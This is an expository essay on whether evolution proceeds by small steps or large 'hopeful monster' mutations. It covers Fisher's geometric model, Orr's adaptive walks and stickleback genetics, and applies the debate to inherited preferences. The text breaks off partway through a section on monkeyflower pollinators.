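# Incremental adaptation and hopeful monsters in the evolution of utility functions

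## The debate over small steps and large leaps in evolution

Animals inherit likes and dislikes along with limbs and organs, so natural selection can change their tastes. Since the nineteenth century, biologists have argued over whether selection can improve bodies bit by bit or whether improvement must wait for a lucky leap. The same question applies to inherited tastes.

The fitness of a heritable type is its expected reproductive success. Mutation produces new types regardless of what would help their bearers. Selection makes the fitter types more common, and sometimes a new mutation spreads to every member of the population, which geneticists call fixation. Incremental adaptation is improvement through a series of small heritable changes, each of which selection favours when it appears.

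The American geneticist Sewall Wright made the idea of a fitness landscape famous in the 1930s. For a single trait, such as how strongly an animal likes meat, the landscape is a curve. The horizontal axis runs from indifference to obsession, and the height of the curve shows the fitness of an animal with that strength of liking. If the curve has a single hill, small steps are enough. Wherever the population starts, a slightly stronger or slightly weaker liking does better, so the population climbs until it reaches the top.

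Now suppose the fitness landscape has two hills. Perhaps a mild liking suits a scavenger and a fierce one suits a hunter, while an animal in between wastes its strength on hunts it abandons halfway. A population on top of the lower hill is at a local optimum, where no small change would make it fitter, although a very different type would be. The low ground between the hills is a fitness valley, and selection removes animals that stray into it. A large enough mutation could cross the valley in a single step.

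### From Darwin to Goldschmidt

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin argued that most evolutionary change comes from slight variations that selection accumulates over many generations. This view was hard to reconcile with fossils, which seldom form a smooth series, and Darwin blamed the gaps on the poor state of the geological record. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins quotes Darwin's remark that anyone who rejects this view of the record "will rightly reject my whole theory".

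Before Darwin, the French zoologist Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire believed that monstrosities could found new species at once, and some biologists continued to defend evolutionary leaps after Darwin. In 1894 the English zoologist William Bateson collected cases in which one body part takes on the form of another, and named this homeosis. Bateson noticed that such changes could match, in one step, the differences between species, as Dietrich, Davis and Jacobs (2009) recount in *Homeotic Mutants and the Assimilation of Developmental Genetics into the Evolutionary Synthesis*. He concluded that species are distinct because variation comes in jumps, and that selection working on continuous variation does not explain the gaps between them. The Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries and other early geneticists developed a similar mutation theory of evolution, in which a period of rapid mutation could produce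 a new species within a generation.

Researchers soon found striking examples in fruit flies. In 1915 Calvin Bridges, who worked in Thomas Hunt Morgan's laboratory at Columbia University, found flies in which the third segment of the thorax resembled the second, so that in extreme cases the fly had four wings instead of two. In 1926 E. I. Balkaschina, in Moscow, found a mutant with leg-like structures where its antennae should have been. Bridges and Theodosius Dobzhansky wrote in 1933 that a single gene mutation could alter even fundamental structures, but added that such mutants were obviously not new species.

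Richard Goldschmidt, a German geneticist who moved to Berkeley in 1936, said he first used the phrase "hopeful monster" in a lecture at the Chicago World's Fair in 1933, and remembered using it "half jokingly". *Whence Hopeful Monsters*, an article from the National Center for Science Education, quotes the printed version, in which Goldschmidt described rare mutations that produce monsters by changing the rates of decisive processes in the embryo. He wrote that such a monster could start a new evolutionary line "if fitting into some empty environmental niche".

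A hopeful monster is an organism with a single large mutation that happens to suit some niche. In *The Material Basis of Evolution* (1940), Goldschmidt illustrated the idea with the Manx cat, whose tail vertebrae are fused. The cat is just a monster, but the same deformity in *Archaeopteryx*, an early bird with a long bony tail, would have spread the tail feathers into a fan and, he thought, greatly improved its flight.

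Goldschmidt accepted that small mutations accumulate and produce variety within a species, but he denied that they could carry a lineage across the "bridgeless gaps" between species. He proposed two mechanisms that could. The first was the systemic mutation, a wholesale rearrangement of the chromosomes that would set up a new chemical system and redirect development. This idea rested on his rejection of the gene as a separate particle, and he had no direct evidence for it. The second was a mutation in a gene that controls the timing of development, which he supported with evidence from flies.

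Goldschmidt's account of the fly with legs for antennae illustrates his proposed timing mechanism. A fly larva carries small packets of tissue, called imaginal discs, that later grow into adult parts such as legs and antennae. He supposed that a disc can respond to a chemical signal only once it is mature enough. In a normal larva, the leg discs are mature enough when the signal for legs first appears, but the antennal disc matures later, responds to a later signal, and becomes an antenna. In his account, the mutation speeds up the antennal disc so that it matures at the same time as the leg discs, receives the same signal, and grows into a leg.

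His student Werner Braun tested part of this by transplanting discs between larvae. Mutant antennal discs grew into legs even in normal hosts, and normal antennal discs grew into antennae even in mutant hosts, which suggested that the mutation had changed the disc and not the signal. Dietrich and colleagues point out that later research has moved far from Goldschmidt's theory of developmental speeds, but his broader idea has held up better. Because an embryo already has the machinery for making a leg, a slight genetic change can put a whole leg in a new place. Goldschmidt described such changes as "small from the genetic point of view but large in the morphogenetic result".

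### Rejection and partial return

The biologists who combined Mendel's genetics with natural selection in the 1930s and 1940s, in what became known as the modern synthesis, rejected Goldschmidt's hopeful monsters. The statistician R. A. Fisher had already argued that the larger a random change to a well-adapted organism, the less likely it is to help. Dobzhansky objected in 1941 that a large change in development is usually harmful, and fatal if it leaves a fly without a gut. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson wrote in 1944 that "the appearance of a mutant individual is not evolution". A single mutant has to breed and its mutation has to spread through a population, and Goldschmidt had given little thought to how that would happen.

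Wright made the same complaint in 1941, but he and Goldschmidt later worked on the problem together. By 1950, Wright's theory of evolution allowed for mutations of large effect. Goldschmidt began to write about population structure and selection. Part of their disagreement was over whether large mutations could spread under known rules, and the two men moved closer on that question, but systemic mutations did not gain the same acceptance.

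Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist at Harvard, reopened the debate in 1977 with an essay on the return of hopeful monsters. He recalled the official derision of Goldschmidt during his student days in the 1960s, and predicted that biologists would largely vindicate Goldschmidt within the decade. Gould defended a much narrower idea than Goldschmidt had proposed. According to Corliss's (1978) summary, Gould looked for the key to large mutations in genes that control the development of embryos. He did not expect a reorganisation of the genes to produce a complete wing with feathers. NCSE's *Hopeful Monsters* says that Gould rejected most of Goldschmidt's actual argument and kept some useful insights.

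Many biologists remained unconvinced by Goldschmidt's idea of hopeful monsters. When his book came out again in 1982 with an introduction by Gould, the geneticist Brian Charlesworth titled his review *Hopeful Monsters Cannot Fly*. In 2008 the biologist Olivia Judson wrote that the idea had begun to make a comeback, and Jerry Coyne, in *Hopeless Monsters*, called her article inaccurate and irresponsible.

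### Large effects, new kinds and uneven speed

The debate is heated partly because people conflate the claims that a mutation can have a large effect, that a mutation can create a new kind of organism in one step, and that the speed of evolution varies. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

Nobody disputes that mutations can have large effects. Some mutant flies have legs in place of antennae, and they breed true under laboratory care. In the wild they would soon die, because they move clumsily and lack important senses. The debate is over whether selection ever keeps such mutations, and genetic studies have since found cases in which it does.

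The claim about new kinds requires much more, because a new kind of organism needs a body that works, a way of life that suits it and, in most animals, a mate. In plants, a doubling of the chromosomes can reproductively isolate a line from its parent species within a generation, which meets a narrow definition of a new kind. Goldschmidt's critics doubted that a single mutation could produce a new and complicated adaptation, and were not concerned with cases like chromosome doubling.

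The astronomer Fred Hoyle compared natural selection to a hurricane assembling a Boeing 747 in a junkyard. Dawkins replied that the comparison misrepresents selection, which works in small steps, but fits one kind of large mutation. An example would be a child of eyeless parents born with a working eye, including a lens, an iris, a retina and the necessary nerves. Many improvements would have to occur together, and their probabilities multiply. If there were only ten independent improvements, each with a chance of one in a thousand, the chance of all ten at once would be one in 10<sup>30</sup>.

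Dawkins contrasts this with the Stretched DC8, an airliner that engineers made by lengthening an older one. The longer plane has more seats, cables and reading lights, but these are copies of parts the older plane already had. Snakes evolved in a similar way. They have many more vertebrae than their ancestors had, and since no snake has half a vertebra, some snakes must have had at least one more than their parents. Each extra vertebra comes with its own nerves, blood vessels and muscles, but the embryo already has the machinery for building such a segment, so a mutation need only cause it to build another. Dawkins finds it easy to believe that one mutation could add half a dozen vertebrae.

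Dawkins also classes the fly with legs for antennae as a small change to the embryo with a large effect on the adult. He and Goldschmidt therefore largely agree on the embryology, but they disagree about what follows from it. A change can be simple enough to happen in one step without being useful, as the fly shows. Goldschmidt needed simple changes that also opened up a new way of life, and his example of *Archaeopteryx* with a fused tail was a conjecture.

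The claim about speed comes from the theory of punctuated equilibrium, which Niles Eldredge and Gould proposed in 1972. It holds that most species change little for long periods, and that evolution is concentrated in short bursts when new species form. These bursts are short only on a geological timescale. In *Punctuated equilibria*, their later restatement of the theory, Gould and Eldredge describe them as "geologically instantaneous, even if tolerably continuous in ecological time". For example, a small population isolated behind a mountain range might change by ordinary small steps, then return and replace its parent species. The fossils on the parent species' side of the mountains would show an abrupt change from one species to the other.

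Dawkins reports a calculation by the botanist G. Ledyard Stebbins, who imagined a mouse-sized animal under selection for larger size so weak that no observer could measure it. To grow from 40 grams to the weight of an elephant (over 6,000,000 grams), the lineage would need about 12,000 generations, or some 60,000 years at five years a generation. Palaeontologists would call this change sudden, even though weight would increase by only roughly a tenth of one per cent per generation.

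Punctuated equilibrium does not need hopeful monsters, so bursts of change in the fossil record are not evidence for Goldschmidt's theory. Gould is partly responsible for the confusion, since he championed both ideas and later allowed that new species might arise, as Goldschmidt had argued, through a rapid reorganisation of the genome. The history *Punctuated equilibria in the 1970s* finds that punctuated equilibrium took on a coordinating role in his wider view of evolution only after 1977, and that this wider view differed starkly from his view in 1972.

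### Utility functions as inherited traits

These examples are about bodies, but the same debate can be applied to preferences. A utility function is the inherited scale of likes and dislikes that an agent acts to maximise, and a valuation is the weight it gives to one thing or action, such as eating. Treating a utility function as a heritable trait means assuming that valuations, like leg lengths, vary between individuals, that offspring tend to resemble their parents in them, and that mutations raise or lower them. The agent need not be aware of its valuations. It only has to behave as if it had them, as a moth that flies toward a light behaves as if it valued doing so. Unlike leg length, a valuation is subject to selection only through the choices it leads to.

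An animal's utility function need not weight each thing in proportion to the offspring it brings, as Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) explain in *Information, evolution and utility*. If an agent fully understood the causes and probabilities at work in its world, the best utility function would contain only the expected number of its descendants. No real agent understands this much. For example, the chance that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth is about 2 per cent, and it varies with age and health. Mutation and selection can easily make a sexual urge stronger or weaker, but producing an animal that knows these figures is vastly harder.

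Their example of carrots makes the same point. If some animals like carrots a little more than others do, selection favours those whose choices lead to the most surviving offspring, however complicated the link between carrots and offspring. A brain with inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would also have to evolve by trial and error, and far more things would have to be right for it to work. Animals could not learn this knowledge instead, because none lives long enough to work out by experiment which nutrients lead to healthy births.

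Tastes substitute for knowledge that the agent lacks, so a valuation should reflect only the part of an action's benefit that the agent does not already take into account. Courtship can matter a great deal to fitness and still need no weight of its own in the utility function, if the agent likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it. Weights can also become outdated. An urge to put on twenty pounds of fat before winter made sense when famine was a real risk, but it persists among people who have plenty of food.

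Psychologists report that the utilities on which people base their decisions are routinely higher than the enjoyment they get from the results. Robson and Samuelson (2010), in *The Evolution of Decision and Experienced Utilities*, argue that this gap may solve an evolutionary design problem.

Dawkins's two aeroplanes apply quite well to utility functions. A mutation that strengthens an existing liking, even one that doubles it, increases something the animal already has. Inborn knowledge of nutrition, arriving in one generation, would correspond to his Boeing 747. Samuelson and Swinkels brought hopeful monsters into the theory of preferences in a footnote. They observed that the utilities in their model can evolve through adjustments such as "make the agent like steak a little more", and wrote that evolution can raise fitness in this way without relying on hopeful monsters.

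## How the size of a mutation affects its chance of helping

Fisher's objection to large mutations, which the founders of the modern synthesis often repeated, is a short geometric argument in his book *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). It explains why a slightly stronger taste for steak is more likely to help an animal than a rebuilt brain. The argument has gaps, and the biologists who filled them found that large mutations play a larger role in adaptation than Fisher had allowed.

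### Fisher's geometric model

Suppose an organism's fitness depends on n independent traits, such as leg length, coat thickness and strength of appetite. Every possible organism is then a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each trait. One point, the optimum, combines the best value of every trait, and fitness falls with distance from it. *Quantifying Organismal Complexity using a Population Genetic Approach* shows the model with two traits, where types of equal fitness lie on a circle around the optimum and each mutation is an arrow from the parent's position to the offspring's.

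Let z be the organism's distance from the optimum and r the length of the arrow. Fisher assumed that the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. The mutation helps if the arrow ends inside the circle of radius z around the optimum. With three traits the circle becomes a sphere, and with more traits, a higher-dimensional sphere.

To find how often this happens, split the arrow into a part of length a that runs straight towards the optimum and a part that runs sideways. By Pythagoras's theorem, the square of the new distance is

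(z − a)² + (r² − a²) = z² − 2az + r²

which is less than z² only when a is greater than r²/2z. Sideways movement is a cost, because it disturbs traits without bringing the organism nearer to the optimum. This cost is a second-order effect, meaning that it grows with the square of the mutation's size, while progress towards the optimum is a first-order effect, which grows in proportion to the size. If a mutation shrinks to a tenth of its length, its progress shrinks to a tenth but its cost shrinks to a hundredth. Small mutations owe their advantage to this difference.

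When n is large, most of a random arrow runs sideways. The useful part a then follows roughly a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of r/√n. Dividing the required progress by this standard deviation gives r√n/2z, so the chance that a mutation helps is about

1 − Φ(r√n / 2z)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

For an organism with 25 traits that is one unit from the optimum, a mutation of length 0.1 has about a 40 per cent chance of helping. The chance falls to about 16 per cent at length 0.4, 2.3 per cent at 0.8 and 0.1 per cent at 1.2. These figures use a normal approximation, which overstates the chance for the largest mutations. At 1.2, the exact figure is roughly half as large. No mutation longer than twice the distance to the optimum can help. As *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems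 and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) points out, even a mutation directly towards the optimum would then overshoot and leave the organism farther away than it started.

*Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (2016) derives from Fisher's formula that a mutation has a fair chance of helping only if its length is of the order of z/√n, where z is the distance to the optimum and n is the number of traits. The value of z/√n is a fifth of that distance with 25 traits and a hundredth of it with 10,000.

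When there is only one trait, a mutation can only raise or lower it. Any change smaller than 2z helps if it goes in the right direction, which happens half the time. A mutation of length 1.2 therefore has a one in two chance of helping when there is one trait, compared with about one in a thousand when there are 25.

Fisher compared adaptation to focusing a microscope. If the image is slightly blurred, a small turn of one knob has roughly an even chance of sharpening it, but a large turn of every knob at once will almost certainly make it worse.

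### Adjusting one valuation or redesigning a mind

Fisher wrote about organisms in general, and biologists test his model on bodies and microbes. The model can also represent preferences if some of the traits are valuations. The application below uses invented numbers and does not measure how minds evolve.

Suppose every valuation in an animal's utility function is 0.2 units too strong or too weak, and a mutation typically shifts each valuation it affects by 0.08 units in a random direction. If it affects only one valuation, it helps half the time. If it affects 25, it helps about 16 per cent of the time, and if it affects 100, about 2.3 per cent. With 400 valuations, the chance is about three in 100,000. The typical shift per valuation is the same in all four cases, but the more valuations a mutation shifts, the less likely the improvements are to outweigh the damage.

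This favours a mutation like the one Samuelson and Swinkels described, which makes an animal like steak a little more, but only if the mutation has little effect on the animal's other traits. A mutation that strengthens appetite might also affect growth or sleep. Geneticists call these multiple effects pleiotropy, and each side effect adds a dimension in which the mutation can do harm.

The shift also has to be small compared with the error in that valuation. *Adaptive mutation of biochemical reaction constants* (2007) considers a version of Fisher's model without pleiotropy, in which each mutation alters a single reaction constant. If mutations were usually small compared with the errors in these constants, about half of them would help. Helpful mutations are rare, so mutations must typically range beyond the largest change that could help. The same could be true of tastes. If most mutations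 that affect a liking for meat either abolish it or turn it into an obsession, few of them will help, even though the liking is a single trait.

The odds are far worse for inborn knowledge of nutrition, which would need many new parts at once. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, compares two ways of opening a combination lock with 23 wheels of letters. At one guess per second, guessing whole combinations would take about 10<sup>25</sup> years, while keeping each correct letter would take about ten minutes. For a lock with L wheels and b letters on each, guessing whole combinations takes b<sup>L</sup> attempts on average. The time needed when correct letters are kept grows only in proportion to L, even if the letters have to be found in a fixed order.

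A large population hardly improves the guesser's prospects. With 26 letters, a billion guesses are enough to find a sequence of about six letters, and a billion individuals who each make a billion guesses can expect to find a sequence of only about twelve. Arthur concludes that a complex adaptation is unlikely to have arisen all at once, as a hopeful monster. However, every correct letter in the lock example brings a reward, and defenders of large leaps dispute that every step towards an adaptation does the same. A stepwise search for nutritional knowledge would work only if partial knowledge helped the animal.

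### Kimura's correction

Fisher calculated how often a new mutation helps. But a helpful mutation must also reach fixation to change a population, and most do not. A new mutation begins in a single individual, which may die in an accident or leave no offspring that carry it. In a large population, the chance of fixation is about twice the mutation's selective advantage, so a mutation that gives its bearers 1 per cent more surviving offspring has about a 2 per cent chance of fixation.

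In 1983 the geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that Fisher had neglected a helpful mutation's chance of surviving the early generations, as Orr (1999) recounts in *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation*. Small mutations are more likely to help, but large ones that do help are more likely to survive. Kimura combined the two probabilities and found that mutations of intermediate size contribute most to adaptation.

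We can make a rough calculation for the organism with 25 traits by assuming that mutations of every size are equally common and that a helpful mutation's advantage is proportional to its size. The number of mutations of a given size that reach fixation is then proportional to that size multiplied by the chance of helping.

| Length of mutation | Chance of helping | Number fixed, compared with length 0.1 |
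|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 1.7 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 2.3% | 0.45 |
| 1.2 | 0.1% | 0.04 |

Under these assumptions, the most productive mutation length is about 0.3, nearly a third of the distance to the optimum. The real figure is probably lower, because small mutations are almost certainly more common than large ones. Even with Kimura's correction, mutations longer than the distance to the optimum contribute almost nothing, so the correction does not support Goldschmidt's hopeful monsters.

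Population size also affects which mutations spread. *The inevitability of unconditionally deleterious substitutions during adaptation* (2013) shows that when mutations are rare and their effects small, the course of evolution depends on population size multiplied by fitness, and hardly on either alone. An advantage that reliably spreads through a million animals may therefore be lost by chance among a hundred. Slightly harmful mutations can also spread through a whole population by chance. *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals* describes the resulting balance, in which a population settles slightly away from the optimum, where the gains from helpful mutations offset the losses from harmful ones. If this holds for tastes, an evolved valuation would stay near its best strength but not exactly at it.

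### Orr's adaptive walks

Kimura's correction applies to a single step. H. Allen Orr, an American geneticist, studied the whole series of steps, called an adaptive walk, by which a population approaches an optimum. After each mutation spreads through the whole population, the population is closer to the optimum, and the next helpful mutation is smaller on average.

Orr found that the sizes of the mutations fixed over an entire walk follow a nearly exponential distribution. There are many small steps and a few large ones, and each equal increase in size reduces the number of steps by about the same factor. The largest step in a walk is on average far larger than Fisher's argument implied.

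Orr's first derivation assumed that the effects of new mutations shrink as the population approaches the optimum, which may be unrealistic for many traits. In 1999 he dropped this assumption in computer simulations. His simulated organisms had 25 traits and started one unit from the optimum, and new mutations had an average length of 0.1 throughout the walk. He ran 200 to 500 walks for each case and collected more than 12,000 fixed mutations. Their lengths were distributed nearly exponentially whether he stopped the walks after 75, 90 or 95 per cent of the distance to the optimum. Orr found the same pattern whenever small mutations were more common than large ones and the average mutation was small compared with the starting distance.

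He also looked at how much a mutation changes a single trait. On average, the change is about 0.8 times the mutation's total length divided by √n. With 25 traits, a mutation of length 0.4 shifts a typical trait by only about 0.06 units. A mutation can therefore be large overall while changing each trait only slightly.

The size of a mutation matters only relative to the remaining distance to the optimum, so early steps can be large without being monstrous. When the organism with 25 traits is one unit from the optimum, a mutation of length 0.4 has a 16 per cent chance of helping. When it is only a quarter of a unit away, the chance for a mutation of the same length, calculated exactly, is about one in two million.

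In Fisher's model, a large helpful mutation never crosses a fitness valley. The sphere of equal fitness has no dents, so if a large mutation ends inside it, every smaller mutation in the same direction does too. A large early step is therefore a faster way up a slope that a series of smaller steps could also have climbed. If an animal's liking for meat is much too weak for its current habitat, for example, a mutation that doubles the liking could help, but so could one that strengthens it by half. Goldschmidt was interested in cases where the halfway form would be less fit than both the original form and the final one.

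Some experiments are consistent with the idea that badly adapted populations have more room for large improvements. *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection* reports on bacteria that began with defects of varying severity in their protein-making machinery. The populations whose founders had the worst defects gained 5, 10 and 12 mutations specific to that machinery, and the others gained none. Similarly, *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* estimates that the average beneficial mutation in the virus gave an advantage of 2.6 per cent with the drug oseltamivir and 1.6 per cent without it.

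Orr's walks begin with a population at a distance from a fixed optimum. Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp (2014), in *Fisher's geometric model with a moving optimum*, found that when the optimum moves, the distribution of step sizes depends strongly on how fast the environment changes relative to the population's ability to adapt. This makes sense because a population that stays close to a slowly moving optimum never has the large initial distance to cover that makes large steps useful. By the same reasoning, a taste that tracks a gradual change in the food supply should evolve mainly by small steps, while large steps are more plausible after a sudden change in diet.

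### Long jumps on a rugged landscape

Fisher's landscape shows that large mutations are a poor way to finish climbing a peak. Because it has only one peak, it leaves out the possibility that a large mutation reaches a higher one. Judging hopeful monsters fairly requires a landscape with many peaks.

Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, studied mutations so large that the fitness of the new type is unrelated to the fitness of the old one. They compared rugged fitness landscapes to the Alps, where a person who moves one metre sideways stays at almost the same height, but someone who moves 50 kilometres could end up at almost any height. A mutation this large is like drawing a new type at random.

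Suppose that 10 per cent of all possible types are fitter than the present one. A long jump then has one chance in ten of finding an improvement. If it succeeds, it lands at random among the fitter types, so on average half of them are fitter than the new type. Now only about 5 per cent of all types are improvements, so the next success takes about 20 attempts instead of ten. The average wait doubles after each success.

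For a large population, Kauffman and Levin estimated the number of improvements after G generations as

S = log₂ G + 1

A thousand generations would produce about 11 improvements, and a million would produce only about 21. Each further improvement takes roughly as long as the whole search up to that point. A larger population makes little difference, because it speeds up the start but the total time still roughly doubles with each improvement.

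They tested the formula on model gene networks with 50 or 100 genes. In each generation they copied the best network, left one copy unchanged, rewired half the connections in each of the others, and kept the best result. The number of improvements closely matched the prediction. They also tried random routes for a travelling salesman visiting 100 cities, and found about 0.8 improvements for each doubling of time, slightly fewer than the formula predicts.

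Kauffman and Levin also varied the number of changes they made at once. Single changes brought rapid improvement at first, but the search stalled after about 60 steps. Searches with two or three simultaneous changes kept finding improvements for longer. The search was slower with four changes than with three, and slower still with long jumps. They argued that once a search has found a good hill, continuing to jump away wastes that information. They thought the best strategy was to ignore the local slope at first and follow it later.

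According to these results, hopeful monsters can succeed for a brief period. Half of all long jumps improve a type of average fitness, but only one in a thousand improves a type in the top thousandth. Living animals come from long lines of survivors, so they are presumably much fitter than a random arrangement of their genes would be. The formula covers only how often jumps help, so a rare jump could still bring a very large gain. But a long run of such jumps is unlikely.

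Kauffman and Levin's landscape is very different from Fisher's, but in both, large changes work best when a type is badly adapted and rapidly become less useful as it improves. In Fisher's model, this happens because a large change disturbs too many traits that were nearly right. On Kauffman and Levin's rugged landscape, it happens because fewer better types remain.

### Which conclusions depend on the assumptions

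Fisher's percentages depend on assumptions that no real organism meets exactly, but the advantage of very small mutations depends on much weaker ones. On any smooth slope, a small enough change helps about half the time, provided that mutations are as likely to go in one direction as in the opposite one. This is because the gain from moving uphill is proportional to the size of the change, while any loss from the slope's curvature is proportional to the square of the size. The result holds however many peaks lie elsewhere and whether or not the traits are equally important. It fails at a local optimum, where no small change helps, and on flat ground, where small changes make no difference. If mutations weaken a liking more often than they strengthen it, the chance shifts away from one half.

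If some traits matter more than others, types of equal fitness lie on a stretched ellipse instead of a circle. A mutation then has to be smaller to be safe in an important trait than in an unimportant one. The chance that a mutation helps still falls with its size, but n is no longer a simple count of traits. An animal with thousands of tastes might behave in the model like one with a few dozen if most of its tastes barely affect its fitness.

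Fisher's assumption that one mutation can affect every trait is harder to defend. *Pleiotropy and the evolutionary stability of plastic phenotypes* notes that no statistical test can measure everything a mutation does, so evidence cannot refute the assumption. More recent versions of the model let a mutation affect only some traits. In *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms*, each mutation affects just one module, a group of closely connected traits, and the mutation's chance of helping depends on how well that module already works. An animal's tastes could then improve without changes to its skeleton, however complicated the animal is. Whether genes for preferences affect only preferences is an empirical question.

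The effect of adding traits also depends on how mutation size changes with the number of traits, n. In Fisher's original version, the total length r stays the same as n grows, so each trait changes less. Alternatively, the typical change in each trait stays the same, so r grows with √n. *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* reports that this alternative appears to have more empirical support. At a given distance from the optimum, it also makes complexity a greater handicap, because each added trait lengthens the mutation as well as being another trait it can make worse.

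Fisher's argument assumes that traits vary continuously, but genes are strings of discrete letters. *Analysis and Optimization of Probabilities of Beneficial Mutation and Crossover Recombination* (2025) adapts the argument to strings, where distance is the number of positions at which two strings differ. On landscapes where fitness rises steadily towards the optimum, the best mutation rate still falls as fitness increases. This agrees with Orr's finding that the useful steps become smaller along the walk.

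Orr also assumed that mutations reach fixation one at a time. In large populations of microbes, several helpful mutations often spread together and compete. *Competition and fixation of cohorts of adaptive mutations under Fisher geometrical model* reproduces this behaviour in simulations with the simplest form of Fisher's landscape, so the landscape does not require Orr's assumption.

Overshooting is also possible without any large mutation. If a population contains a lot of inherited variation, strong selection can shift its average type a long way in a single generation. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* shows that in a simple case Fisher's limit applies to this shift too. If the shift is more than twice the distance to the optimum, the average ends up farther from the optimum than it began.

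*Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026) gives a related result for programs that search by random mutation and selection. When mutations are small, their sideways parts average out, and the search drifts along the slope even though no single mutation is aimed that way.

*Fisher's Geometric Model as a Tool to Study Speciation* cautions that the model's predictions generally describe overall patterns, not individual genes. The model can give the odds that a mutation of a given size will help, but it cannot show whether a particular taste evolved through one large mutation or many small ones. Answering that question requires genetic evidence from real populations.

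## What genetic studies show about the size of adaptive changes

Geneticists estimate the size of past adaptive changes by comparing living organisms that carry different versions of the same gene, mainly through crosses and genome scans. Both methods detect large effects more easily than small ones, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### How crosses and genome scans measure effects

In a cross, researchers breed two forms that differ in some trait, such as a fish with heavy armour and one with little, and then breed the offspring with one another. Chromosomes exchange pieces between generations, so each grandchild inherits a different mixture of the two genomes. At hundreds of points along the chromosomes, the researchers check whether grandchildren with the heavily armoured grandparent's version have more armour than the rest. A region where they do is a quantitative trait locus,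 or QTL.

Geneticists usually measure a region's effect by the share of the variance it explains. Suppose grandchildren with two copies of the armoured version have 24 more bony plates than those with none, and those with one copy fall halfway between. The three groups normally occur in the ratio 1:2:1, so the region produces a variance of 12²/2 = 72. If the total variance in plate number is 96, the region explains 75 per cent of it. This share applies only to that cross. A QTL can also contain dozens of genes, so one strong region may combine several mutations that spread by selection at different times.

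A genome-wide association study compares many individuals from a population without breeding them. Researchers test millions of variants, one at a time, for a statistical link with a trait. With so many tests, some links will appear by chance, so human geneticists usually accept a link only if the probability of one at least that strong arising by chance in a single test is below one in 20 million. A variant of small effect can pass this threshold only in a very large sample.

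### Armour and hind fins in sticklebacks

Marine threespine sticklebacks have 32 or more bony plates along their sides, while freshwater ones typically have no more than seven, according to *A recurrent regulatory change underlying altered expression and Wnt response*. Marine fish colonised many new lakes and streams after the last ice age, and most of these populations lost plates independently. Pamela Colosimo and colleagues traced most of this loss to a single gene region in *Single Locus Controls Majority of Armor Evolution in Two Populations of Sticklebacks* (2004). Liu, Shikano and colleagues examined 40 traits in a European cross in *Identification of Major and Minor QTL for Ecologically Important Morphological Traits* (2014). They found 52 gene regions significantly associated with these traits, one of which explained 74.4 per cent of the variance in plate number.

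The main gene in this region is *Ectodysplasin*, or *Eda*. Schluter, Marchinko and Arnegard measured its effect on fitness in *Fitness maps to a large-effect locus in introduced stickleback populations* (2021). They put the descendants of a cross between marine and lake fish into a pond and counted each female's surviving offspring. Only one region of the genome, near *Eda*, had a detectable effect. In an Alaskan lake that marine sticklebacks colonised in the 1980s, the freshwater version of the gene reached a frequency of 95 per cent within 20 years, which implies a selective advantage of about 49 per cent. Population geneticists regard even 1 or 2 per cent as strong selection in a population of a thousand.

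However, the freshwater version of *Eda* is ancient, and marine fish carry it at low frequency, so the colonists did not have to wait for a new mutation. The freshwater version may also contain more than one useful change. *Adaptation via pleiotropy and linkage* notes that *Eda* affects how the fish hold their bodies while schooling and the arrangement of the sense organs that detect water movement. These effects could come from one mutation or from several that lie close together. *Molecular mechanisms of Eda‐mediated adaptation to freshwater in threespine stickleback* points out that it is not clear why selection favours the loss of plates in fresh water.

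Some freshwater sticklebacks have also lost their hind fins, a pair of spines attached to a pelvis. *Genetic Architecture of Parallel Pelvic Reduction in Ninespine Sticklebacks* cites a cross in which the region around the gene *Pitx1* explained 65 per cent of the variance in spine length and 47 per cent in pelvic length. Four other regions had smaller effects.

David Kingsley's group narrowed the cause to a stretch of DNA that switches *Pitx1* on in the developing pelvis. *Primer and interviews* reports deletions in this switch in 9 of 13 populations with a reduced pelvis and none of 21 with a full pelvis. When the researchers gave fish without a pelvis a working switch and gene, the fish grew pelvic structures. *Whole-genome Comparisons Identify Repeated Regulatory Changes Underlying Convergent Appendage Evolution* tested other fish species with reduced or missing hind fins and found independent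 deletions in the same switch in most of them.

The sticklebacks lost their pelvis through a small change in DNA that had a large effect on the body, the combination that interested Goldschmidt. But mutations can remove an old structure much more easily than they can produce a new one, and losing the pelvis did not make the stickleback a new kind of fish.

Kwakye, Sanda and colleagues (2026), in *Variable jackpot individuals provide most alleles for repeated, rapid adaptation to freshwater*, followed fish that looked more like complete hopeful monsters. They studied three Alaskan lakes, each stocked with about 3,000 sea-going sticklebacks. All three populations crashed within a few generations and then recovered, mostly through the descendants of rare fish that carried dozens of freshwater variants at once. In one lake, about 1 per cent of the sampled fish carried such a set two years after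 stocking. A year later about half did, and by the sixth year every sampled fish was descended from the rare carriers.

These carriers differed from their neighbours in many useful ways at once, and they happened to suit a new habitat. But they probably inherited their variants from recent matings between marine and freshwater fish. Those variants had already undergone many generations of selection in other lakes. A population can therefore adapt in a sudden leap even if the parts of the adaptation evolved gradually elsewhere.

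### Flower colour and pollinators in monkeyflowers

Bumblebees pollinate the pink-flowered monkeyflower *Mimulus lewisii*, while hummingbirds pollinate its red-flowered relative *M. cardinalis*. Where the two grow together, this difference in pollinators alone prevents more than 99 per cent of possible crosses. A gene region called *YELLOW UPPER* (*YUP*) determines whether yellow pigment spreads through the petals.

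To test the effect of *YUP*, botanists moved each species' version into the other species. They backcrossed the plants for four generations, so that each one kept about 97 per cent of its own species' genome, and then counted pollinator visits at a field site in California.

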